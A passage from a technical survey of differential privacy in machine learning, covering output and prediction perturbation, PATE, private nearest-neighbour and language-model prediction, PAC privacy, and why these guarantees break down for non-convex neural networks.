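| 10⁻⁷ | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| 10⁻³ | 17.6% | 43.1% |
| 10⁻² | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| 10^(−1.5) | 24.8% | 24.6% |

At λ = 10⁻⁷ the noise vector has an average length of about 500,000, while the penalty holds the true weights below 4,000, so the published model is almost entirely noise. At λ = 0.01 the noise hardly matters, but the penalty alone raises the error from 15% to 23%. Most of the error that privacy adds at the best setting therefore comes from the bias of the penalty. A dataset of network connections showed the same pattern. The best model without noise had an error of 0.2%, and the best private model, at λ = 0.01, had an error of 3.0%. At that λ, even the model without noise had an error of 3.3%.

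These errors are for the λ that turned out to work best. Choosing λ by looking at the data leaks information, so Chaudhuri and colleagues also provide a private way to choose it. The trainer splits the data into one part per candidate value plus one part for testing, trains a private model with each value on its own part, and counts each model's mistakes, z, on the test part. It then picks a model at random, with probability proportional to e^(−εz/2). Each record is in only one part, so the whole procedure is ε-differentially private.

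With five candidates and ε = 0.5, the chosen model makes at most 18 more mistakes than the best one, with 95% probability, or about one percentage point on the hospital's test part of 1,667 patients. Training each model on a sixth of the data hurts accuracy more, because it makes the noise six times as large at the same λ. Chaudhuri and colleagues judged the Adult dataset too small for this procedure.

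Some penalties do not limit how much one record can change the trained weights. The lasso penalty, for example, is not strongly convex, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that on some datasets changing one record changes the lasso solution a great deal. *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (2026) still studies noise on the finished lasso weights, but it uses a weaker measure of privacy, which is how much the distribution of the weights changes on average rather than in the worst case when one record changes. This noise always raises both the training error and the error on new data. Because it is independent of the data, its squared effect in a linear regression adds to the existing error.

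### Adding the noise after a fixed number of steps

The sensitivity bound holds only for the exact minimum, but on a small problem it is easy to correct the bound for an approximate one. If the hospital's solver checks that the gradient is within a tolerance of 0.01, as in approximate minima perturbation, the sensitivity rises only from 0.01 to 0.0102.

Large problems need a different approach because trainers often stop stochastic gradient descent (SGD) after a few passes over the data, far from any minimum. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, bound the sensitivity of the weights after k passes of SGD, whether or not they are near a minimum. The trainer shuffles the records, runs ordinary SGD and adds noise once at the end.

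Their proof compares two training runs on datasets that differ in one record, with the records in the same order. The order doesn't depend on anyone's data, so a guarantee that holds for every fixed order also holds for a random one. The privacy gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling, which is a problem for DP-SGD, therefore doesn't arise here.

The runs stay identical until they reach the differing record. There the two gradients can point in opposite directions, and the step pushes the weights apart by at most 2ηL, where η is the step size. At every other step both runs use the same record. Such a step can't widen the gap if the loss is convex and smooth and η is at most 2/β, the same fact that underlies the bounds for DP-SGD's last weights. The differing record comes up once per pass, so after k passes the distance is at most

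2kLη

When each step averages the gradients of b records, the differing one has 1/b of the weight, and the bound falls to 2kLη/b.

This bound has no ridge penalty, but stopping early has a similar effect. If τ is the sum of all the step sizes, ηkn/b, then the sensitivity is 2Lτ/n, the same as for an exact minimum with λ = 1/τ. If the hospital drops its penalty and takes 10 passes in batches of 50 with η = 0.01, τ is 20 and the sensitivity is 0.004, as if λ were 0.05. The noise is a fifth of what the hospital's usual λ of 0.01 would require for the same replace-one guarantee. But if the averaged loss has a curvature of 0.0125 in each direction, as in the earlier estimate, these 2,000 steps go only about a fifth of the way to the minimum.

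With a ridge penalty, the steps on shared records again bring the two runs' weights closer together. Wu and colleagues use a step size of 1/(λt) at step t, once that is small enough to meet the smoothness condition. A step on the differing record then pushes the weights apart by at most 2L/(λt). By the last step T, the contraction has multiplied this push by t/T, leaving at most 2L/(λT). Training for k passes gives k pushes and T = kn steps, so the total is at most 2L/(λn), which doesn't depend on k. This equals the bound for the exact minimum, but it holds wherever training stops.

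Wu and colleagues also divide this second bound by b, which is wrong because larger batches mean fewer steps and so less contraction. With linear losses x·w and a ridge penalty, for example, the final weights are exactly −1/λ times the average feature vector for any batch size and any number of passes, and replacing one record can move them by 2/(nλ). The experiments with a ridge penalty used batches of 50, so they added far too little noise for the reported ε. The experiments without a penalty are not affected.

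Wu and colleagues also suggest that, with a penalty, the trainer can stop when the training error levels off. But the proof compares runs of equal length, and the error on two neighbouring datasets may level off after different numbers of passes, so the trainer has to fix the number of passes in advance or check closeness to the minimum as the hospital did.

Output perturbation is practical because the training code doesn't change. In a database system that already ran SGD, adding it took about 10 lines of Python, while two methods that add noise at every step needed dozens of lines of C inside the training loop. Those methods ran two to three times slower with batches of 10 and up to six times slower with single records, but the difference almost disappeared with batches of 500.

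### More than two classes

A classifier for ten classes usually consists of ten yes-or-no classifiers, each trained on every record. Wu and colleagues classified images of handwritten digits this way and gave each classifier a tenth of ε, which multiplies the noise by ten. *Multi-Class Support Vector Machine with Differential Privacy* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2025) instead solves one joint problem for all the classes and adds Gaussian noise once to the resulting table of weights.

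A support vector machine resembles penalised logistic regression but uses the hinge loss. Its parameter C multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so it corresponds to 1/λ. With two classes the sensitivity is 2C/n, which is the familiar 2/(nλ). For the joint problem it is (2C/n)·√λ_max(G), where G is a small matrix describing how that problem compares the classes. In the variant that Park and colleagues mainly use, √λ_max(G) is √2 for any number of classes.

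Solving one joint problem instead of training ten separate classifiers reduces the noise by less than the factor of about seven implied by an even split of ε. The ten weight vectors can be treated as one release, whose ℓ₂ sensitivity is √10 times that of a single classifier. Gaussian noise then has to grow by a factor of 3.2, compared with 1.4 for the joint problem. Park and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier private support vector machines on standard multi-class datasets.

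### A proposal for smaller noise in high dimensions

Gaussian noise on M weights is a random direction multiplied by a random length, and the length grows with √M. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces product noise, which keeps the random direction but draws the length as the absolute value of a single normal number, multiplied by a constant that depends on M, ε and δ. According to the paper's analysis, at δ = 0.00001 the expected squared length of product noise is smaller than that of classical Gaussian noise from 14 dimensions upward, and only about 1/127 as large in very high dimensions. In tests of output perturbation for logistic regression, the private model reached 95.6% accuracy on the text dataset RCV1 at ε = 0.1, compared with 93.8% for the model without noise.

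The privacy proof has an error, though. It compares the probability densities of two noise lengths and cancels the directions, but omits the area of the sphere that the noise at each length is spread over. At distance r, that area grows as r^(M−1), and the density at a single point falls by the same factor.

The omission matters because only the noise along the line between the two neighbouring weight vectors hides the record. A random direction in M dimensions has only about 1/√M of its length along any given line. In high dimensions, the product noise along that line therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.43Δ/ε, whatever δ is, while the classical Gaussian formula gives 4.8Δ/ε at δ = 0.00001. An attacker can check on which side of one dataset's true weights the published weights fall along that line. At ε = 0.1, this test alone shows that δ is at least 0.06. The paper's accuracy figures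 therefore come with weaker privacy than it states.

### Keeping the noisy weights hidden

If the trainer keeps the noisy weights secret and publishes only a few results computed from them, the privacy protection might be stronger than what post-processing guarantees. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) examines this for a linear regression model with several outputs and Gaussian noise on its weights. The paper treats the model as a generator that turns an input vector into one synthetic record.

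Hiding the weights does not improve the privacy guarantee if the attacker chooses the input. For any input, there are neighbouring datasets on which a single output reveals as much as all the weights. In a model with one output, such as the hospital's, an attacker who knows in which direction a patient's record would push the weights can ask for the score in that direction. That score reveals as much as the weights would, because the other directions contain no information about the patient.

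If the inputs are random and stay secret, the attacker doesn't know which combination of weights produced each record. Pierquin and colleagues prove that releasing the records then gives a stronger privacy guarantee than publishing the weights, provided that there are far fewer synthetic records than input features. They describe the practical impact as limited, since real generators are far more complicated than linear regression.

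### Reconstructing a record

An attacker may want to learn more than membership. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) studies when an attacker who knows every other record and the training settings can recover a record's whole feature vector from noisy weights. The paper measures privacy by ρ, where the Rényi divergence of every order α between outputs on neighboring datasets is at most ρα. For Gaussian noise, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and a ρ of about 1 corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001.

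The attack again uses the zero-gradient condition. At the exact minimum, the gradient of the objective without the target record is a multiple of the target's feature vector. The attacker evaluates that gradient at the noisy weights to estimate the vector's direction. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with output perturbation and suitable training settings, the attack succeeds once ρ is much larger than the number of features d.

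They also prove that no attack on any private method can succeed when ρ is much smaller than d, as long as the features are spread out enough. For independent, normally distributed features, the attacker's average squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the error from always guessing the mean. If the records lie in a subspace with only s dimensions, the threshold drops to ρ ≈ s. Experiments on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs agreed with the theory.

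Replacing one of the hospital's patients can move the weights by 0.02, which with σ = 0.097 gives ρ ≈ 0.02. The attacker's error would be at least 99.8% of the error from guessing. To reach ρ = 20, the hospital would have to cut its noise by a factor of about 30, and ε would be around 50. Membership inference becomes feasible at a much lower ρ, once it is well above 1.

Noise on the weights does not prevent model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to guess a hidden feature of a person from the other features and the outcome. In one published example, attackers inferred a genetic marker from a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack exploits a true relation between genes and dose, so it works equally well on patients who were never in the training data. In the doctoral thesis *A Study of Stability in Data Privacy*, Wu (2016) found that output perturbation gave much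 more accurate models than the functional mechanism at the same ε, and that the more accurate models were easier to invert.

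## Prediction perturbation: noise on the model's answers

Output perturbation protects a model that anyone can download, but many models stay on a server and only answer users' queries. Prediction perturbation, also known as private prediction, protects only those answers. The trainer fits a model without noise, keeps its weights secret, and adds noise to each answer before sending it.

Dwork and Feldman proposed the standard definition of private prediction in 2018, and *Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) restates it. An attacker sends queries one at a time and can choose each one after seeing the answers so far. The interface is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such attacker, the whole exchange satisfies the (ε, δ) bound with respect to the training data. One ε therefore has to cover all the answers, and each new answer uses part of it. If a second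 user sends the same query, the server can return the stored noisy answer without using any more of ε, because this is post-processing.

An accuracy figure for prediction noise means little without the number of answers it covers. This caveat applies to Jarin and Eshete's comparison of all five methods, in which prediction noise appeared to reduce accuracy very little.

### One score from the hospital's model

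Suppose a doctor sends a feature vector x of length 1, and the hospital returns the score w·x plus noise. One patient can move the trained weights by at most 0.01, and therefore the score by at most 0.01, because x has length 1. The classical Gaussian formula gives a noise standard deviation of σ = 9.69 × 0.01 ≈ 0.097.

Noise of 0.097 on every weight would shift this score by the same typical amount, because independent Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction. For a single query, the doctor gets an equally good answer either way. Noisy weights can answer any number of further queries with no additional privacy loss, whereas with prediction noise, every patient must be protected again for each query.

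If an attacker sends almost the same query 100 times and averages the answers, the noise in the average shrinks by a factor of ten. To answer 100 queries within the same ε of 0.5, the hospital needs noise of 0.97 on each score, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73%. For 10,000 queries the noise would be 9.7, close to the upper limit of 11.8 on true scores.

Queries that point in different directions need less noise. If 20 queries are perpendicular to each other, their scores together contain the same information as the 20 weights, so one patient can change the whole list by only 0.01 in ℓ₂ norm. Adding noise of 0.097 to each score is then enough to protect all 20. But anyone who has these answers can compute a full set of noisy weights from them, so the hospital has in effect published its model by output perturbation.

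Prediction noise has a small advantage if the hospital wants δ = 0. Laplace noise on one score has a standard deviation of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for gamma-type noise on the weights, which has to hide a change in any of 20 directions. Under basic composition, this advantage disappears by the fourth answer.

Every number here depends on the sensitivity of 0.01, which relies on the ridge penalty and on training reaching the exact minimum. Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for neural networks in general. Private prediction for neural networks usually limits each record's influence by splitting the training data instead.

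### PATE: teachers, votes and a student

The best-known method of this kind is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, from Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It works as follows:

1. Split the private records into disjoint shards, for example 250 of them.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each shard, with ordinary software and no noise.
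3. For each query, let every teacher predict a class, and count the votes for each class.
4. Add independent Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to every count, and return the class with the highest noisy count.
5. Use steps 3 and 4 to label a limited number of public, unlabelled examples, and train a new model, the student, on them.
6. Publish the student and keep the teachers secret.

Answering queries with the noisy votes alone is a form of prediction perturbation, and the privacy budget limits the number of answers. Training a student model on public examples labelled by these votes removes the limit. The student's weights are post-processing of the noisy labels, so users can query it any number of times without further privacy loss. The trainer needs unlabelled data that resembles the private data but requires no protection.

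PATE works with any kind of model because its privacy proof doesn't depend on how the teachers work or are trained. Adding a record changes one shard and therefore affects only one teacher, and the proof allows for that teacher's predictions changing completely. The teacher can be a neural network or a random forest, and its training need not reach a minimum. The trainer only has to make sure that a record's shard doesn't depend on the other records, since otherwise adding one record could change many shards.

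Splitting the data makes each teacher less accurate. *Private-kNN* (Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CIFAR-10, where each of 250 teachers would have 200 images and an accuracy below 50%.

### The cost of a vote

When one teacher changes its vote, one class loses a vote and another gains one. The two changes add up to 2, so Laplace noise of scale 1/γ costs up to 2γ per answer. (Papernot and colleagues write in passing that a large γ gives strong privacy, but by their own formula it is a small γ that does.)

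At γ = 1 the noise is about the size of a single vote, which hardly matters among 250 teachers, but each answer uses ε = 2 of the privacy budget. Under basic composition, 1,000 answers use ε = 2,000, which gives no meaningful guarantee. At γ = 0.05, the noise has scale 20, but 1,000 answers still use ε = 100. Advanced composition lowers this to about 26.

These figures hold for any votes, including a tie that one teacher could tip. Real votes are often lopsided. If 225 of 250 teachers agree, changing one teacher almost never changes the result, so the answer reveals almost nothing about any one record. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues built this into the accounting. Their bound depends on q, the probability that the noise makes a class other than the favourite win. With two classes and a lead of g votes,

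q ≤ (2 + γg) / (4e^(γg))

For γ = 0.05 and a lead of 200, q is at most 0.00014. The moments accountant assigns each query a smaller privacy loss when q is smaller. If all 1,000 queries had votes of 225 to 25, ε at δ = 0.00001 would be about 0.5, compared with about 21 if the accountant ignored how strongly the votes agree.

At γ = 1, the same votes would give an even smaller ε of about 0.13, compared with 2,000 under basic composition. Less noise gives a smaller ε here because the outcome is then practically certain, with or without any one record. But this ε applies only to this set of votes, and a single tied vote among the 1,000 could raise it by as much as 2.

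Because ε now depends on the private votes, publishing it also leaks information. The 2016 experiments report the raw values, with an estimate that hiding them would take noise of scale below 0.5 in one case and below 1.0 in the other. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, argue that PATE doesn't meet the definition of private prediction because its ε depends on the data. A server that stops answering when its data-dependent ε reaches a limit also reveals information by stopping.

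In those experiments, 250 teachers labelled images for a student. For house numbers (the SVHN dataset), 1,000 labels gave ε = 8.19 when the privacy accounting included the teachers' agreement, and the student reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% without privacy. For handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 labels gave ε = 2.04, and the student reached 98.0%, compared with 99.2% without privacy. Individual teachers were right only about 84% of the time on MNIST and 83% on SVHN. Voting corrected many of their errors, and the student was more accurate than the votes because it also learned from the unlabelled images.

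### Declining to answer

Queries on which the teachers disagree use the most privacy budget, and their labels are also the least likely to be right. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes answering only queries on which enough teachers agree. The server adds noise to the largest vote count and compares it with a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. If the count falls short, the student gets no label. If it passes, the server adds new, smaller noise to the vote counts and returns the class with the highest result. The threshold test uses little privacy budget because its noise is large, and only answered queries use additional budget for a label.

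They also replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise. One changed vote moves two counts by 1 each, so the ℓ₂ sensitivity is √2, and the Rényi cost of an answer at order α is at most α/σ². The results, with ε adjusted for agreement, were:

| Task | Labels used | ε | Student | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
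| Adult, census income | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph, 150 printed symbols | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Glyph is the hardest test, with 65 million private images, 5,000 teachers and many wrong labels. A version that also skips queries the student can already answer reduced ε to 0.84 on Glyph, with 73.2% accuracy. Publishing a safe version of these ε values would increase them by less than half. The students' unlabelled examples came from the same datasets as the private ones, so results would likely be worse for a trainer whose public data differ from the private data.

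The gain from Gaussian noise may be smaller than the 2018 analysis suggests. Papernot, Song and colleagues calculate that with a lead of 4σ, the probability of picking the wrong class is about 10⁻⁷ with Gaussian noise and about 2% with Laplace noise. But their formula gives 0.2% for Gaussian noise with two classes. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a family of noise distributions that includes these two, and found nearly the same trade-off between privacy and label accuracy for Laplace and Gaussian noise.

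Voting works poorly for a model like the hospital's. Suppose the hospital trains 100 teachers on 100 patients each, and 80 of them predict that a certain patient will return. One record changes the yes count by at most 1, so a single answer needs noise of 9.69 on that count, and the majority comes out wrong about once in 1,000 tries. If the same ε has to cover ten answers, the noise rises to 31 and one answer in six is wrong. With 100 answers, 38% are wrong. A privacy analysis that takes the teachers' agreement into account would help with the easy patients, but adding noise to the weights loses less accuracy to begin with.

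### Private training against private prediction

Van der Maaten and Hannun ran the first experiments on this question in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020). They fixed the number of answers B that the model must give and compared five ways to make those answers private. Output perturbation, objective perturbation and DP-SGD protect the model itself. The other two methods protect only the answers, by adding noise to each score or by voting among models trained on disjoint shards of the data. For the voting, they used Dwork and Feldman's version, which returns each class with a probability that grows exponentially with its votes.

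Each experiment with linear models on MNIST was repeated 100 times. Adding noise to the scores did badly throughout. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting among 256 models worked best for a few answers, but objective perturbation became better at about 80. At δ = 0.00001, objective perturbation and DP-SGD were at least as good as voting for any number of answers, and DP-SGD did best for 100 answers.

They also trained a neural network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, comparing only DP-SGD and voting (with 16 models) because the other methods need a convex loss and a linear model. At ε = 1, DP-SGD was more accurate after about five answers. Voting was more accurate mainly when B was small and ε large. The network reached 86.6% accuracy without privacy, and even at ε = 5 the best private version was at least 30% below that.

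Some of the study's choices put voting at a disadvantage. Its accounting has the privacy loss grow with B, or with √B when δ is above zero, and doesn't reduce it when the voting models agree, which is where PATE gets most of its savings. Van der Maaten and Hannun suspect that this is the main reason private prediction did so badly. Another choice favours private training, because their Gaussian version of objective perturbation relies on the 2012 proof that treats the noise and the gradient as independent. The known fix covers models with two classes, and MNIST has ten, so the true ε of that method may be higher than stated. The DP-SGD results don't have this problem.

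With small training sets and δ = 0, voting performed better than output and objective perturbation because averaging many models reduces overfitting. The other two methods gained more from additional data.

### Nearest neighbours and changing data

Later work found settings where private prediction performs better. *Private-kNN* avoids the small shards by using individual training records as voters. For each query, the server uses a feature extractor trained on public data to find the most similar private records, counts their labels, and adds noise to the counts.

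This scheme counts every answer against every record's privacy budget, whether or not the record took part. *Private Prediction Strikes Back!* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces Ind-KNN, which gives each record its own budget, uses it only when the record votes, and drops the record once the budget runs out. This works only if a record's eligibility to vote doesn't depend on the other records. Choosing the 100 nearest neighbours would break this condition, because removing one of them would give the 101st a vote. Ind-KNN therefore lets every remaining record vote if its similarity to the query is above a fixed threshold. It publishes a noisy count of the voters and adds more noise to the vote when that count is higher.

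On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Ind-KNN beat a linear model trained with DP-SGD on the same features when answering fewer than 2,000 queries. Ind-KNN compares better when the data change, for example when people ask a company to delete their records. To reach 96.0% accuracy over 2,000 queries, DP-SGD needed ε = 1.5 if it trained once, but 6.2 if it retrained after every 100 queries. Ind-KNN needed 2.0 in both cases, since removing a record requires no training.

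The 96% is due in large part to the feature extractor, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million public images. With an older extractor, ResNet-50, DP-SGD reached 86.2% over 1,000 queries at ε = 0.5, while Ind-KNN reached 79.4%.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues mention another use that private training cannot match. If users don't share their answers with each other, the server can give each user a separate privacy budget, so 50 doctors could each get the accuracy that one doctor would get alone. If the 50 doctors pooled their answers, ε would be up to 50 times as large.

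### Language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so a page of text takes hundreds of private answers. The model already draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so mixing that distribution with one that doesn't depend on the private data can provide privacy without added noise. According to Flemings and colleagues, a 2022 method that mixes in the uniform distribution needs an ε of about 60 to be practical.

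In PMixED, the trainer splits the private text into disjoint parts and fine-tunes a copy of a public language model on each. For every token, the server picks a random subset of the copies and mixes each one's distribution with the public model's until the Rényi divergence between the two is within a set limit. It then averages the results and samples the token from the average. The limit is the total privacy budget divided by the number of tokens T, which the server fixes in advance, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the copies agree. PMixED outperformed DP-SGD at ε = 8 on two large text datasets. The more tokens the budget has to cover, the closer the output gets to that of the public model.

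SubMix, an earlier system, uses up its privacy budget at a rate that depends on how closely its models' predictions match, so the budget can run out before it has produced all T tokens. In AdaPMixED, a follow-up to PMixED, the privacy loss also depends on the queries, and the system screens them to reduce that loss.

Private answers from a language model can also serve as synthetic data. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025), Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues prompt a model with several sensitive examples and combine the resulting next-token predictions. Grouping similar examples makes the predictions agree more, so their median changes less when one example changes. This lowered the privacy loss considerably compared with an earlier leading method, though the final ε again depends on the data.

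### Noise scaled to disagreement

Some recent methods get far better accuracy by replacing differential privacy with a different guarantee. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy limits how much an attacker can learn on average when the training set is chosen at random. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) applies it to classifiers. The trainer draws 128 overlapping subsets of the data so that each record is in exactly 64 of them, trains a model on each subset, and secretly picks one model to answer queries. For every query, all 128 models predict a class. The server adds noise to the chosen model's prediction in proportion to how much the models disagree, with no noise if they all agree, and releases the result.

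An attacker learns a little from each answer about which subset is the real one. The server tracks what an ideal attacker would believe so far and weights the 128 models accordingly when it measures their disagreement. With this weighting, the total leakage is the sum of the leakage from each answer, even if the attacker chooses the queries cleverly. Leakage is measured as mutual information, the average amount that the answers reveal about the secret choice of subset. At 2⁻³² per query, a million queries reveal at most 0.00023. An attacker can then guess whether a given record was in the real subset with at most 51.08% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. At this setting, the classifier reached 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A student model trained on 210,000 such answers about public images reached 91.86%.

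An ε of 0.04 would also limit the success of membership inference to about 51%, and Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas use this as a reference point. But differential privacy holds for every dataset, while mutual information is an average, which can hide a rare but severe leak. A mutual information budget of 0.00023 would allow a mechanism to reveal the secret subset outright about once in 20,000 runs. The mutual information guarantee also depends on the random choice of subset, so it does not cover a model trained on all the records.

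*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) extends the method to language models, using 128 fine-tuned versions of the small model GPT-2. When both methods had the same limit on membership inference, the PAC method kept 98% of the improvement it could reach without privacy, for outputs of 100 to a million tokens, while PMixED kept at most 56%, and between 1% and 3% at a million tokens. PMixED's guarantee is the stronger kind, so matching the two on membership inference alone favours the PAC method. The PAC guarantee also doesn't stop the system from printing memorised text. In one experiment, some of the models had memorised a planted string, and an attacker could not tell whether the real model was one of them. The system still printed the string, about equally often whether or not the real model had memorised it.

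### Unlimited answers

In theory, the number of records needed to answer a single query privately is proportional to the VC dimension of the model class. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 20 for linear classifiers like the hospital's. According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024), the known methods need about √m times the VC dimension in records to answer m queries. Doubling the number of records therefore allows four times as many answers, but any fixed training set can still answer only a limited number of queries.

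Naor and colleagues prove that the limits on private training also apply to a predictor that relies only on its training set. If it could answer unlimited queries, one could query it on many points and publish the answers, which together amount to a private model. But for some simple tasks no private model exists. One example is learning a cutoff on a single number, such as a blood value, above which the answer is yes. Without privacy, a few records are enough to learn the cutoff approximately. With differential privacy, the number of records needed grows with the number of possible values, and the task is impossible if there are infinitely many.

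Naor and colleagues get around this by letting the predictor learn from the queries as well. In each round, it splits its labelled records into small groups, trains a classifier on each, and answers queries by a private majority vote, with close votes using most of the privacy budget. At the end of the round, it relabels the queries so that they all fit one rule, and these become the training set for the next round. A set of n records supports roughly (n/VC)² queries, where VC is the VC dimension. If n is somewhat larger than VC², each training set is larger than the last, and the predictor can keep answering indefinitely. Because the queries influence later answers, Naor and colleagues extend the privacy definition to protect them too.

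The relabelling makes the construction slow in general. The construction also assumes that the queries come from the same population as the training data, so a few unusual queries could make the predictor inaccurate for everyone. Stemmer adapts it to work when only a fixed fraction of the queries come from that population and an attacker chooses the rest. He also relaxes the privacy definition so that the size of the first training set no longer has to grow with the number of queries. For rules that set a range for each feature, he gives a fast algorithm that needs a training set whose size grows only in proportion to the number of features.

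### Noise on confidence scores without a proof

Some defences add noise to a model's answers but have no differential privacy guarantee. The best known is MemGuard (Jia and colleagues, 2019). Many membership inference attacks use a classifier's confidence scores, because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. MemGuard trains its own attack of this kind, then looks for a small change to the scores that makes the attack no better than random guessing. It never changes which class has the highest score, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

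Because MemGuard leaves the predicted class unchanged, it also cannot provide differential privacy. The predicted class has no randomness, so one extra record can change it outright, just as it can change the weights of a model trained without noise. MemGuard also has no privacy budget, so nothing limits what an attacker can learn from many queries. In 2021, Choquette-Choo and colleagues published attacks that use only the predicted class. For example, an attacker can measure how much distortion it takes to change the prediction for an input, which tends to be more for training records. MemGuard does not stop these attacks because it does not alter the predicted class.

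## Why objective and output perturbation do not carry over to neural networks

Jarin and Eshete compared the five places for noise in 2021, testing all five on logistic regression but only input, gradient and prediction perturbation on deep networks. They wrote that they had not found reproducible methods for objective and output perturbation in deep networks. Little has changed since. Ngo, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues review the classical methods in *Q-ShiftDP* (2026), a paper on private quantum machine learning. They say that objective and output perturbation generally need strong convexity and a global optimum, and that perturbing the loss is rarely practical for modern deep learning.

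A usable version of objective or output perturbation for neural networks would need a bound on one record's influence that holds for the trained network, an optimiser that meets the conditions of the proof, and published code that others can check. For logistic regression, the ridge penalty provides the bound and ordinary solvers meet the conditions. Both privacy proofs fail even for a loss with one weight and two local minima.

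### A minimum that jumps

Suppose each record holds two numbers, x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1, and its loss is

ℓ(w) = ¼(w² − x)² − yw

If all n records have x = 1, the training objective is

J(w) = (n/4)(w² − 1)² − Sw

where S is the sum of the y values. At S = 0 there are two equally deep valleys, at w = +1 and w = −1, with a hump between them at 0. Any other S tilts the objective and makes one valley slightly deeper.

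If a dataset has S = −0.5, its minimum lies just below −1. Adding one record with y = 1 raises S to 0.5 and moves the minimum to just above +1, a jump of about 2 regardless of n. In the hospital's logistic regression, by contrast, one patient can move the weights by at most 0.01, and this limit shrinks as 1/n when λ is fixed.

Output perturbation has to add enough noise to hide the largest possible change in the trained weight, which here is 2. At the hospital's ε of 0.5 and δ of 0.00001, the classical Gaussian formula gives σ = 9.69 × 2 ≈ 19.4, for a weight whose useful values are +1 and −1. Adding more records does not reduce this noise. Most datasets have one clearly deeper valley, but the noise cannot be reduced for them because the guarantee has to hold for every dataset, including those whose valleys are nearly equal in depth.

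The objective itself barely changes in this example, since one record changes J(w) by at most 1.25 for any w between −1 and 1. But the sensitivity of the objective is easily confused with the sensitivity of its minimiser. *DPrivBench* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about differential privacy, includes a question on this distinction. It describes a mechanism that adds noise to an exact minimiser but scales the noise to the sensitivity of the function being minimised, and asks whether the result is private. It need not be, and the benchmark classes one model's answer of yes as a fatal error.

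Real networks have tied minima on every dataset, because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but not the predictions. The networks that Jarin and Eshete trained have two hidden layers of 64 units each. Each layer has 64! possible orderings, about 10^89, so every good solution has up to 10^178 equally good copies. A sensitivity bound describes a single minimum, so the trainer would have to add a rule for choosing among the copies, such as sorting the units by their first weight. But if two units have almost the same first weight, a tiny change in the data can reverse their order, which also swaps all their other weights.

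A trainer can always bound the sensitivity by shrinking the finished weight vector to length at most R. Two such vectors are at most 2R apart, so adding noise with σ = 19.4R to each weight is enough for any network and any training method. With a million weights, however, the noise vector is about 19,400 times as long as the longest allowed weight vector.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

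Nobody trains a large network to an exact minimum, so a bound on the weights after T steps would be enough. Wu and colleagues proved such a bound for convex losses. On a non-convex loss with smoothness constant β, a step of size η on a shared record can stretch the distance between two training runs by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. If every step uses all the records and the loss has slope at most L, the distance after T steps is at most

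(2L/(nβ)) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − 1)

For η = 0.1, β = 1 and T = 1,000, the factor (1 + ηβ)^T is about 10^41, so dividing it by n makes no practical difference.

A cruder bound is much smaller. Each step has length at most ηL, so two runs from the same starting point are at most 2ηLT apart after T steps, which is 200 for L = 1. This bound holds for any loss, and clipping can enforce the slope limit L. But the bound doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and the hospital would need to add noise of about 1,900 to every weight.

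The exponential growth does occur on the two-valley loss. Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0, on the hump, with η = 0.1 on the averaged objective. With 10,000 records, the first step moves the weight by only 0.000005, in opposite directions for the datasets with S = −0.5 and S = +0.5. Each further step multiplies the distance from the hump by about 1.1. After 100 steps, the two runs are more than halfway to opposite valleys, and they settle there soon afterwards. With a hundred times as many records, this would take only about 48 more steps.

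Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, proved that this behaviour limits the stability bounds that can hold in general. They study uniform stability, the most that replacing one training record can change the expected loss on any example. With a constant step size, the known bounds are of order 1/n for strongly convex losses and T/n for convex ones, and they show that neither can be improved in general. For non-convex losses, they construct a case in which the distance between two runs grows exponentially with T, using a quadratic loss that curves downwards in one direction, as the two-valley loss does on its hump. A better bound therefore needs further assumptions about the loss or the data.

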